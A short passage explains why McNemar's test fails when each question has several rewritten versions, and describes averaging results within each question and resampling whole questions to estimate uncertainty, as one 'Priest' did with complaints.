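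McNemar's test no longer applies directly when each question has several rewrites, because answers to versions of the same question are not independent. The researcher can instead average each group's results within each question, take the difference between groups, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions. Priest did this with complaints, keeping all versions of each complaint together.
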